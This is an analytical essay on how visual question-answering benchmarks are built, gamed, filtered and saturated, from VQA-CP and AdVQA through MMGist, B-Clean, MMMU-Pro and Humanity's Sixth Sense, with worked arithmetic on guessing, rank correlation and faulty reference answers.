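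Hudson and Manning object that VQA-CP may unfairly penalize models for learning real features of their training data, since an educated guess is reasonable when no better evidence is available. This is a good argument against treating a VQA-CP score as a measure of visual ability. It is a weaker defense of the models, because the image provided better evidence.

### Scoring well by reversing the habit

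Over the next two years, researchers published methods that raised scores on VQA-CP. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) showed that much of the improvement could come from knowing how the test was made. An answer that is common in training is probably rare in the test, so a model can raise its score by avoiding it.

Their simplest demonstration ignores the picture and all but the first few words of the question. It counts how often each answer occurs in training for that type of question, then picks an answer at random with probability proportional to 1 divided by the count. Suppose "no" occurs 90 times and "yes" 10 times. The program then says "yes" with probability

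(1/10) / (1/10 + 1/90) = 0.9

A second demonstration takes an ordinary trained network and always discards its highest-scoring answer. A third trains the network on each question a second time with an unrelated picture and penalizes it for giving the correct answer. The last column of the table gives each method's score on questions held back from the training set, for which the common answers are the same as in training.

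| Score (%) | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-back questions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 |
| Best published score for each type | 72.78 | 31.12 | 47.24 | – |
| Random answers, reversed | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 |
| Ordinary network, favorite discarded | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 |
| Network penalized with unrelated pictures | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 |

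Reversed random answers beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. Their overall score of 31.81% was slightly higher than the 31.30% of GVQA, the model that Agrawal and colleagues designed to process the picture first. Random answers were useless on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work.

Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP has no separate validation set (questions for choosing a model's settings), so many researchers chose the settings that did best on the test itself. They also usually showed that a method did no harm on ordinary data by retraining it on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and there is less of a habit to reverse. The penalized network in the last row lost only 2.7 points when retrained on VQA v2, but 10.5 points on the held-back questions without retraining.

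Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number. They also suggest that new benchmarks use several kinds and degrees of shift. VQA-CP was meant to fix one shortcut, but once its makers published the rule behind it, that rule became a shortcut too. Any single, known reversal would have the same problem. Balanced pairs are less vulnerable to it because neither the usual answer nor its opposite is right for both pictures.

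### Generated games next to real pictures

A generator can also replace a benchmark's questions whenever they leak. *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 18 visual games and tests whether scores on them relate to performance on real pictures. In one game, the model must work out which face of a cube is on top after a series of rolls. In another, it counts stacked blocks, some of them hidden. Each question states the rules in text and shows the position in a picture. A separate program solves or replays each puzzle to confirm the answer and check whether other answers are also valid.

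The benchmark has 1,000 generated questions and 400 about real images and videos, chosen because they require similar skills. Across 25 models, scores on the two parts correlated at 0.935. That is encouraging, but the models ranged from small open ones to leading commercial ones, and almost any two sensible tests will correlate highly across a range that wide.

The agreement is weaker among the strongest models. Liu and colleagues give separate scores for four skills, and combining these gives the following totals.

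| Score (%) | Generated games | Real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 73.9 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 59.0 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.3 | 58.2 |

GPT-5.6-Sol leads Gemini by about 15 points on the games but is slightly behind on real pictures, where Qwen rises from last to third. With only 400 real questions, gaps of two or three points mean little, but GPT-5.6-Sol's large lead on the games clearly doesn't carry over to the real pictures. The games seem good for telling strong models from weak ones, but much less useful for choosing between two strong ones.

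New questions protect against memorized answers, but developers can still train a model on the same games. Liu and colleagues also released nearly 24,000 generated training examples, made separately from the test questions but from the same 18 games. Training on them may well raise a model's game score without improving its vision in general. The 400 real questions would then be the better guide to general vision, because a gain on the games alone would suggest that the model had only learned those games.

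## Throwing out the questions that models can answer

Benchmark designers can get endless questions from a program that generates scenes, or they can collect questions from people and discard the ones that current models already answer. Some filter during collection and keep only questions that a model gets wrong, while others delete questions from existing benchmarks. The remaining questions are harder, but the choice of filtering models affects what the benchmark measures.

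### Writing questions until a model fails

The instructions for the VQA dataset asked workers to stump an imaginary robot. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) asked workers to stump a real model, MoViE+MCAN, which had won the 2020 VQA competition. Each worker looked at a COCO photograph, typed a question about it, and saw the model's answer, continuing until the model got a question wrong or the worker had tried ten. Other workers then checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the picture was necessary and sufficient to answer the question. Ten more people supplied reference answers.

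Workers tried 208,932 questions and reported beating the model with 40.94% of them. The checks confirmed 75,571, or 36.17% of all the questions tried. The team drew 46,807 of the confirmed questions at random to make the AdVQA benchmark.

| Score (%) | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78 | 89.01 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the copy that workers attacked | 73.58 | 13.89 |
| MoViE+MCAN, another copy | 69.81 | 30.02 |
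| UNITER-Large | 73.58 | 29.66 |
| MMBT | 49.27 | 30.80 |
| M4C, which can read text in pictures | 67.66 | 36.57 |
| BERT, question only | 43.59 | 30.24 |
| Most common answer per question type | – | 31.86 |

The two copies of MoViE+MCAN have the same design but started training from different random numbers. The attacked copy scores 16 points lower on AdVQA, so some of the questions probably exploit quirks of that copy. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because Sheng and colleagues used AdVQA's validation questions to choose the best version of every other model. But much of the difficulty carries over to models that nobody attacked, since the other models in the table that use pictures also lost 18 to 44 points.

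The AdVQA scores are too close together to rank the models well. UNITER-Large leads MMBT by 24 points on VQA v2 but trails it by one point on AdVQA, where neither beats a program that gives the most common answer for each question type.

The attack also changed what people asked about, because workers learned that the model was bad at counting. In an earlier release of AdVQA, Sheng and colleagues found that 42% of the test questions had a number as the answer, compared with 12% in VQA v2, and 18% were yes/no questions, compared with 38%.

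In *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) had workers write questions to fool models over three rounds, and retrained the models between rounds on the questions they had got wrong. Each question went to one of three models, chosen at random. Workers needed only 1.6 tries per picture on average to fool a model, and checks confirmed that the models had answered 38.1% of the roughly 243,000 questions incorrectly.

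Retraining did little to protect the models. The confirmed error rate rose from 35.2% in the first round to 49.0% in the second, then fell to 34.4% in the third, when the team added other kinds of pictures. UNITER-B, one of the attacked models, scored 72.70% on VQA v2 but 18.81% on the new test. Training it on all three rounds raised its score on the new test only to 24.10%, while people scored about 78%.

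BUTD, an older model that no worker attacked, scored 19.71%, about the same as the attacked models. In AdVQA, by contrast, the attacked copy did much worse than the rest. Spreading the attack over three models may have made the questions less specific to any one of them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Some newer benchmarks accept only questions that leading models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of academic subjects. Some include a picture and the rest are text only. Before experts could submit a question, the organizers tested it on leading language models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate training then gave feedback, and organizers and expert reviewers decided which questions to include. After the release, the organizers invited the public to report faulty questions.

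Leading models scored low when the exam was released, which Phan and colleagues see as a sign of the gap between the models and human experts. But the admission rule removed questions that the models could answer, so their scores would have been low even if they were fairly capable in these subjects. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of the models' ability. Later models were not used to select the questions, so their scores are easier to interpret.

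### MMStar's text-only filter

Filtering an existing benchmark takes less work than writing a new one. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) built MMStar from six existing benchmarks. It gave their questions, without the pictures, to eight language models. The share of questions that at least six of the models answered correctly was 57.2% in ScienceQA and 46.2% in AI2D. Some questions, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", contained their own answers.

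The team removed every question that more than two of the eight models answered correctly. They then ran 16 vision-language models to sort the remaining questions by difficulty, and people chose the final 1,500. *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024) lists their sources: 424 from SEED-Bench, 366 from MMBench, 345 from MathVista, 196 from AI2D, 100 from MMMU and 69 from ScienceQA.

GPT-4V averaged 66.0% on the six source benchmarks, while its high-resolution version came first on MMStar with 57.1%. The drop could have several causes, since the final selection was also partly based on difficulty. The near-chance blind score on MMStar in the study by Brown and colleagues is better evidence that the filter worked, because their model, Qwen2-7B, was not one of the eight used for filtering.

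This kind of filter misses guessable questions if the filtering models refuse to guess. Qwen1.5-72B scored 8.8% on SEED-Bench without pictures, far below chance. It scored 40.7% when the team added two worked examples to the prompt to reduce refusals.

Refusals also complicate MMStar's evidence of contamination. Sphinx-X-MoE, a vision-language model, scored 43.6% on MMMU without pictures, 17.9 points more than Mixtral-8x7B, the language model it was built from. MMStar interprets this as a sign that MMMU questions had leaked into Sphinx-X-MoE's later training. But Mixtral's own score rose from 25.7% to 35.1% when it was given two worked examples, which closes about half of the gap.

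### MMGist's three filters

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, applied the idea to 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and added two more filters.

| Filter | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Models can answer from the text | 9,465 | 13,785 |
| Nearly all models answer with the picture | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| The question or its marking is faulty | 1,569 | 7,262 |

For the text filter, five models answered each question eight times without the picture. The team removed a question if the average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. This took out 40.7% of the pool.

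Next, 12 vision-language models answered the remaining questions with the pictures, again eight times each. The team removed questions with an average accuracy above 90%. CountBench, a counting benchmark, lost 74.1% of its remaining questions. ZeroBench, a 2025 benchmark whose makers called it impossible for the multimodal models of the time, lost none.

The team flagged 5,477 possibly faulty questions using five warning signs, such as most models agreeing on an answer different from the reference. It then had five leading models rate each question, and rate it again with one another's verdicts included in the input. If at least three models still rated a question faulty, human experts made the final decision.

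The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, from about 62% to 42%. Scores on expert knowledge fell from 72.9% to 40.3%, while scores on visual logic, which were already low, fell only from 31.1% to 22.5%.

Yuan and colleagues report that the filtered benchmark separates models 78% better. They measure this by the coefficient of variation, which is the spread of the scores divided by their average. Much of the improvement comes from the lower average. The gap between the five best and the five worst models grew by only 20%, from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

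A wider gap in points does not necessarily mean more information. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 75, and both get the same 50 easy ones right. Removing those 50 changes the scores to 60% and 50%. The gap doubles from 5 points to 10, but it is still a difference of five questions. The clear benefit of filtering is that it saves computing time. The full pool took 775 GPU hours to run on one mid-sized model, and the filtered benchmark has 69% fewer questions.

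### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, B-Clean, for comparing a particular set of models. Each model answers the whole benchmark without pictures and without being told that the pictures are missing. B-Clean then removes every question that at least one model got right and compares the models, with pictures, on the rest.

They tried it with three models on three benchmarks. It removed about three quarters of each.

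| Before → after cleaning | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,730 → 428 | 2,000 → 514 | 1,042 → 240 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (%) | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
| GPT-5.1 (%) | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |

The ranking changed on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. Asadi and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that answers that models found without the picture had inflated the original rankings.

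Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MMMU-Pro did not fall after cleaning, even though this removed all 858 questions that the model had answered without the picture, which should have been among its easiest. As with the blind scores, this may be because the "before" scores come from the harder official versions of MMMU-Pro. If the cleaned test used four options, the real drops on MMMU-Pro are larger than the table shows.

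### How many questions does luck remove?

B-Clean treats a question as compromised after a single correct answer from one model, but that answer could be a lucky guess. Asadi and colleagues don't estimate how often this happened. It can be roughly calculated from the number of options, which they give as four for MMMU-Pro and five for the other two benchmarks.

If three models guess at random and independently, the probability that at least one is right is

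*L* = 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)³

for *k* options. This gives 58% for four options and 49% for five. B-Clean would therefore remove about half of a perfect benchmark, in which no question gave anything away. (If the MMMU-Pro questions had up to ten options, the figure for that benchmark would be about 34%.)

Now suppose that at least one model can work out the answers to a share *g* of the questions from the text, and that all three guess on the rest. The share removed is

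*g* + (1 − *g*)*L*

For MMMU-Pro, the share removed was 75.3%, so *g* is about 41%, and lucky guesses account for the removal of another 34% of the benchmark. For MedXpertQA-MM, *g* is about 50% and lucky guesses account for 24%. For MicroVQA, the figures are 55% and 22%. These estimates are crude, because models sometimes decline to answer and may tend toward the same wrong answer, but they suggest that a large minority of the deleted questions needed their pictures.

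Other filters lose fewer good questions because they discard a question only after several correct answers. The table shows the same kind of calculation for four-option questions that give no clue to the answer. The figures for the last two filters are based on each model repeating the same guess every time. If the guesses vary, even fewer good questions are lost to lucky guesses.

| Filter | Removes a question if | Removed by luck |
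|---|---|---|
| B-Clean | any of 3 models is right | 58% |
| MMStar | at least 3 of 8 models are right | 32% |
| MMGist | 5 models average above 50% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro | at least 3 of 4 models are usually right | 5% |

Losing good questions at random makes a benchmark smaller without changing what it covers. B-Clean has a more serious problem, because it keeps only the questions that every model answered wrong without seeing the picture. If one of those models ignored the pictures and repeated its earlier answers, it would score 0% on the cleaned test, while random guessing would average 20% on five-option questions.

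GPT-5.1's 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA lies between these two scores. The selection would produce such a result if the model often repeated its earlier wrong answer. GPT-5.1 answered about 37 of 240 questions correctly. Random guessing would average 48, and would do as badly as GPT-5.1 about one time in twenty. The Gemini models are only slightly above chance. None of the three scores is good evidence of how well these models read microscope images.

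### Why the ranking held in one study and changed in the other

MMGist's filters barely changed the ranking of its 27 models, while B-Clean changed the ranking on two benchmarks out of three. Yuan and colleagues measured the agreement between the rankings before and after filtering with Spearman's ρ:

ρ = 1 − 6∑*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the number of places a model moved and *n* is the number of models. The squared moves in MMGist add up to 50, which gives a ρ of 0.98.

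The same formula shows why the two results are compatible. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking gives a ρ of 0.999 with 27 models but only 0.5 with three. Each of B-Clean's ranking changes was a single swap between neighbors, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini 3 Pro came first every time.

The models in MMGist also differed far more in strength. Their scores on the full pool ranged from 39.7% to 77.3%, and no reasonable filter would put the weakest above the strongest. But models with similar scores changed places. GPT-5 and three others were within 0.4 points of one another before filtering. Afterwards GPT-5 dropped from fifth to eighth, behind all three by up to 4.3 points.

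The rank swaps in B-Clean also depend on only a few questions. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5.1 by about five correct answers out of 428. On the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 leads by about ten out of 514, after trailing by about eight out of 2,000 before cleaning. Differences this small could easily reverse in another run. On the evidence so far, filtering preserves the broad order of models but can't be relied on to separate close competitors.

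### Wrong reference answers among the hard questions

A question with a wrong reference answer looks very difficult, because a model that answers it correctly gets no credit. Any filter that keeps the questions models fail will therefore collect such mistakes. If a share *e* of the questions has wrong reference answers, and a model fails a share *f* of the sound ones, the share of mistakes among its failures is about

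*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong. If the model fails 10% of the sound questions, about 24% of its failures are due to wrong reference answers. If a better model fails only 2% of the sound questions, about 61% of its failures are. People therefore need to check the remaining questions more carefully when a better model is used as the filter.

All 12 models failed on 695 of MMGist's 23,250 original questions. The team checked these by hand and found that 27.8%, or about 193, were defective. Some had wrong reference answers, some were ambiguous, and for others the marking program could not recognize a correct answer. For comparison, Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier audit of ten widely used benchmarks that found wrong labels in 3.3% of cases on average.

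B-Clean has no step for finding mistakes. A model that can't see the picture will match a wrong reference answer mostly by luck, so about half of the faulty five-option questions would remain, compared with 23% of all MicroVQA questions. If so, cleaning roughly doubled the proportion of faulty questions in that benchmark.

MMGist's check has limits too. The human experts saw only questions that the model judges had flagged as faulty, so a mistake that most of the judges overlooked would still be in the benchmark. The judges had also seen other models' answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may share blind spots and that another group of experts might disagree on some questions.

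### Is a filtered benchmark fair?

Critics can object that removing the questions that today's models can answer makes a test unfair to those models, unrepresentative of ordinary questions, and full of wrong reference answers. The evidence supports each objection to a different degree.

The unfairness is clear when a single model does the filtering, as the 16-point gap between the two copies of MoViE+MCAN shows. It seems much smaller when several models do it. Five of the 27 models ranked in MMGist also served as its text-only filter. After filtering, two of them rose in the ranking, two fell and one stayed where it was. The largest fall was four places, by Claude Haiku 4.5. B-Clean uses all the models under comparison as filters, so they share the handicap. A model added later would not have it, and Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing cleaned scores with those of models left out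 of the filtering.

Filtered benchmarks are unrepresentative. AdVQA has far more counting questions than people would normally ask. MMGist kept 96.0% of ZeroBench but only 15.7% of MMMU, so it has a larger share of puzzles and a smaller share of college subjects than the original pool. How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. For example, a low score on AdVQA does not mean a model would fail most questions from ordinary users.

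Wrong reference answers are the easiest problem to prevent. Human checkers reviewed every AdVQA question before it entered the dataset. People then scored higher on AdVQA than on VQA v2 (89.01% against 80.78%), so selecting questions that a model failed did not fill the benchmark with bad questions.

The designers mostly accept the first two criticisms and answer that a filtered test has a narrower purpose. Li and colleagues describe Adversarial VQA as a complement to VQA v2 and ask researchers to report both scores. They acknowledge that their choice of models to attack introduced a bias, and they planned to include a wider range of models. Asadi and colleagues present B-Clean scores as valid only relative to the other models in the comparison.

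These replies work better for some filters than for others. If a model can answer a question without the picture, removing that question from a test of vision is easy to justify, whichever model was used to find it. Removing questions because models answer them correctly with the picture is harder to justify, since those answers may show the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Scores on the remaining questions can still show which model is ahead or whether a later one has improved, but not what share of ordinary visual questions a model can answer. A designer who wants that figure has to keep the easy questions or also report the score on the full set.

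Filters also go out of date. Sheng and colleagues suggested putting newer models in the loop as they appear, and Yuan and colleagues designed their filters so that others could rerun them with new models. Older models then have to be tested again, as with any renewed benchmark.

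## What ten years of scores say about intelligence

Designers keep having to look for harder questions because scores keep rising. In 2015, the best network that Agrawal and colleagues built scored 58.16% on the open-ended questions about photographs in the VQA dataset, while people scored 83.30%. (The 57.75% quoted earlier for this network comes from a part of the test data that developers could use for trial runs.)

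The organizers expected competition over the remaining 25 points. They planned a yearly contest and divided the test data for photographs into four parts, keeping the results on one part, test-reserve, private. If a system did much better on the public ranking than on test-reserve, they would investigate, because its developers might have fitted it to the public questions.

### Passing the human score

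*Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (2021) reported that a model from Alibaba scored 81.26% on VQA v2, compared with about 80.8% for people. Google's PaLI model reached 84.3% in 2022.

These models did not necessarily see better than people, because the scoring rule rewards predicting the most popular answer. Suppose eight of the ten workers say that a wall is "white" and two say "cream". A model that answers "white" gets full marks. So do the eight workers who said it, but each of the other two matches only one of the nine remaining workers and scores 1/3. The workers' average is (8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.87, so the model beats the average person by 13 points just by giving the majority answer.

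The human score also varies between sources. Zitnick and colleagues give 78% for people who could see the pictures, about five points below the usual figure for the VQA dataset. Alibaba's half-point lead is much smaller than that difference, so it is best treated as a tie.

Parity on VQA v2 also did not carry over to harder questions about the same kind of photograph. AdVQA, released the same year, used questions that workers wrote to try to fool a competition-winning model. Most models scored around 30% on it, while people scored 89%.

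### From photographs to college exams

MMMU, released in late 2023, moved from everyday photographs to college subjects. GPT-4V, the strongest model at the time, scored about 56%. AI Stats, a site that collects published results, lists scores in the mid-80s for several models since August 2025. Yue and colleagues found that models scored 17 to 27 points lower on MMMU-Pro, a harder version from 2024, than on MMMU. Later models have made up that difference.

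| Date | Benchmark | Model | Score (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | MMMU | GPT-4V | 56 | The benchmark's makers |
| August 2025 | MMMU | GPT-5 | 84.2 | The developer |
| April 2026 | MMMU | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 86 | The developer |
| September 2024 | MMMU-Pro | GPT-4o | 51.9 | The benchmark's makers |
| November 2025 | MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | The developer |
| May 2026 | MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6 | The developer |
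| November 2026 | MMMU-Pro | GPT-6.2 Astra | 89 | Artificial Analysis |

The May figure comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), which also gives 81.2% for GPT-5.5 and 75.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. The November figure comes from *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

Small differences between the scores reported by different testers mean little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.5% on MMMU-Pro, averaged over the benchmark's ten-option and screenshot versions. Artificial Analysis gave the same model 82%, according to *Life After Llama*.

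MMMU-Pro no longer separates the best models. In late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both had 89% and Gemini 4 Argon had 88%. The test has 1,730 questions, so the margin of error on a score of 89% is about 1.5 points either way. Some of the questions the models still miss may have wrong reference answers, so nobody knows how much higher scores can go.

The laboratories have largely stopped reporting scores on MMMU and MMMU-Pro. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, include neither. In its November 2026 table for Gemini 4, Google DeepMind measures visual understanding with two other benchmarks, Chartography and Blueprint-Bench 2, on which Gemini 4 Carbon scored 72.5% and 58.6% respectively.

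Humanity's Last Exam is a poor measure of vision because most of its questions have no picture. Artificial Analysis counts 272 questions with an image among the 1,000 in HLE-Diamond, the revised version. The best HLE-Diamond score in the October 2026 ranking from Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, was 60.6%, which mostly reflects performance on text.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense

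Some new tests require much less knowledge and still leave a large gap between models and people. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests what people infer from a scene at a glance. It has 522 tasks, 288 with a picture and 234 with a silent video clip. The model must judge, for example, whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, or why someone in a clip has stopped chasing a bus. In another task, it must work out the hidden label on a beaker from the neighboring labels, which go up in equal steps.

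Models write their own answers. Each task has a list of points that a correct answer must contain, with 723 points across all tasks. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, gives the mark only if the answer contains every point on the task's list.

Human reviewers cut 3,466 draft tasks to 522 over three rounds. They mostly rejected tasks that could be solved by looking at a close-up of the picture and tasks where the answer was a matter of opinion. Because people did the filtering, the low scores are not a result of how the tasks were selected, whereas in AdVQA and MMGist they partly are.

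| Score (%) | All tasks | Time and cause | Space | Social | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 97.0 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 55.2 | 45.8 | 36.4 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 43.3 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 48.4 |

GPT-6 Astra's score dropped to 6.6% without the pictures and clips, so guessing gains little. By late October, Gemini 4 Argon had taken first place on the Scale Labs leaderboard with 55.4%. The top two scores each have a margin of error of about four points, so the models are effectively tied.

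The human score of 93.1% comes from twenty people who shared the tasks. Judging by the figures, they gave one answer per task and got about 486 right. People were bound to do well, because the benchmark included only tasks whose answer all the reviewers agreed on. Guo and colleagues say their annotators came from a narrow range of backgrounds, and they treat the results on motives and beliefs as agreement with those annotators rather than as the truth about the people shown. This could explain some of the lead on social questions. It does much less to explain the 41-point lead on spatial questions, such as whether a car fits a gap, because their answers are matters of fact.

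The team sorted 8,573 wrong answers from models by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging a size or the direction someone is facing, 41% to inferring what the picture does not show, and 5% to reasoning. But the second group includes "missed cue" errors, where the model overlooked a decisive detail, and these account for 21% of all failures. If they are counted as perception, nearly three quarters of the errors involve something visible, so the benchmark depends heavily on perception even though it was built to exclude pure perception.

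Guo and colleagues' results suggest faster progress on this kind of task than their conclusion implies. They conclude that current ways of scaling up models have brought limited progress, but Claude Opus rose from 23.5% (version 4.8) to 30.5% (version 5) and 44.6% (version 5.5). OpenAI's Sol models rose from 30.0% (GPT-5.6) to 31.2% (GPT-6) and 46.6% (GPT-6.1). The questions were new, so developers could not have trained these models on them.

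The stronger evidence for their conclusion is that more thinking time did not reliably help. On tasks about what happened before the picture was taken, GPT-6 Astra scored 64% at its "high" setting and 50% at the next setting up, though with only about fifty such tasks, the drop is about seven answers. Showing the model more of each video had a clearer effect, with a gain of 17.9 points when it received up to 500 frames instead of 10.

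### What tools change

A model without tools has to answer from the picture as given. With tools, it can crop the picture, enlarge part of it, raise the contrast, or write a program to measure something, and then look at the result. Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* calls this a shift from "thinking about images" to "thinking with images".

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 questions about scientific images and lets them run code and inspect the images. One image shows a gel that has separated proteins by weight, with a scale of known weights up the side. The model must find spot 22 and give its weight range, which is 40–50 kilodaltons.

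Three models went about this differently:

- **GPT-6 Astra** enlarged the picture four times, looked at it, and gave the right answer. It measured nothing.
- **Claude Sonnet 5.5** cropped the area, measured the marks on the scale, drew reference lines and calculated the weight from the spot's position. It got 48.7 kilodaltons, which is also right.
- **Grok 4.7** viewed images twenty times, with grids and guide lines, and answered 50–70. It seems to have measured from the printed number "22", which sits higher than the faint spot it labels.

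A model can earn the same score by seeing an image well or by measuring it carefully. Artificial Analysis looked at how models without native vision interpret the images. Such a model may still find the answer by using code to read the color of every pixel. A correct answer found this way is evidence of programming and reasoning rather than of vision in the ordinary sense.

Gemini 4 Carbon led in early November 2026 with 64%, or 103 of the 161 questions, and GPT-6 Astra was second with 101. These scores are not comparable with those from most other benchmarks, because each model answers every question three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each answered about three quarters of the questions correctly at least once, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. A score based on single attempts would fall between each model's two figures,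 so it would have shown a smaller difference between the models. The strict rule makes sense for laboratory work, where an answer that changes from one run to the next is of little use.

The headline results compare the models only with one another. They show that leading models still often misread scientific images, but they don't show whether scientists would do better.

The best direct evidence on what tools add comes from *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, in which Guo and colleagues tested the same models with and without tools on 388 of the tasks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% and Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%. In OpenAI's Codex, two models gained 4.9 and 7.5 points, and GPT-6 Astra reached the highest score, 59.3%. With tools, Opus 5 scored nearly as high as GPT-6 Astra did without them on the full benchmark.

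Some of that gain may come from longer reasoning rather than from the tools. Opus 5 produced about 44,000 tokens of reasoning per task in Claude Code and about 2,900 when it answered directly. But extra reasoning alone had little effect in the other tests, so most of the improvement probably comes from the chance to look at the image again.

The remaining errors fit this explanation. Missed cues fell from 154 to 110, and mistaken objects or roles fell from 181 to 147. But the model assumed that things overlapping in the picture were next to each other in space almost as often as before, 101 times compared with 102. Enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth. Agents also made new kinds of errors, sometimes abandoning a correct first impression after further reasoning.

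Tools also complicate comparisons with people. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, gave thirty adults 60 questions. They could zoom in, but they could not use a calculator, search the web or make a sketch. A model with code tools can do the equivalent of all three. A test of whether a system can do a job should include whatever tools it would have at work. To compare its vision with that of people, both sides need the same conditions, which should be reported with the score.

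### Simple questions that high scorers missed

Models that did well in college subjects could still do poorly on tasks that small children manage. *BabyVision*, from January 2026, has 388 questions on tasks that need almost no knowledge, such as tracing a line through a tangle or telling similar shapes apart. Adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, below the level of six-year-olds. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. On a task of counting stacked blocks, the best model scored 20.5%, and people made no mistakes.

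Setting these results next to those for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* shows the same imbalance in three of Google's models.

| Model | MMMU-Pro (%) | Test that needs little knowledge | Model's score (%) | People's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | *BabyVision* | 49.7 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.6 | *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | 32.6 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88 | *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | 55.4 | 93.1 |

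The difference in formats exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because MMMU-Pro offers ten answer options, while *Humanity's Sixth Sense* requires a free-form answer that meets every listed point. But lucky guesses could account for only a small part of a score above 80%.

Results like these go out of date quickly. The models tested on *BabyVision* in January are no longer among the strongest, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of December 2026. Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page, which covers 1,180 questions on mentally rotating and folding objects, reports that people score about 82% and current models far lower. But its model scores all come from the original paper, because there is no live ranking.

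Newer results are mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% without tools on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find small buttons and icons in screenshots of professional software. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 76.9%. So at least one kind of fine perception has improved a lot. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, which tests some of the same recent models, mistakes in basic visual judgment still cause many of the failures. Misjudged size accounts for 62% of the errors on questions about what can fit or work, and misread direction accounts for 42% of the errors on questions about what will happen next.

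### The founders' case, and a model aged 4.74

Agrawal and colleagues chose the task for the VQA dataset because they thought it would need many abilities at once. To answer whether a pizza is vegetarian, a machine must understand the question, recognize the toppings, and know what vegetarians eat. They hoped the task would be "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would require solving the central problems of AI. They thought such a task should draw on knowledge from more than one field and have a clear numerical measure of success.

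Zitnick and colleagues were more cautious about the dataset than about the task, hence their warning about solutions that need no "true AI".

In 2021, a model could pass the human score on VQA v2 and still be far from human performance on slightly different questions, so scoring well on that dataset was not an AI-complete problem. The task as a whole may still be AI-complete, because people can ask anything about any picture, including questions that would test every kind of understanding. A dataset contains only the questions some workers happened to ask, and the more repetitive those questions are, the easier it is to score well without a broader ability to answer questions about pictures.

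Agrawal and colleagues also estimated that their best model performed as well as a child of 4.74 years. They based the estimate on the workers' untested guesses about how old a person would have to be to answer each question, so the two decimal places are falsely precise.

Even perfect guesses about age might not justify the comparison. If we take the middle of each age group, the workers' guesses average about nine years. The estimate of 4.74 years is a little over half of that, and the model's score was a little over half of full marks, which suggests that the calculation multiplied the ages by the model's score. The same method would give the adults who scored 83.30% the ability of children aged seven and a half.

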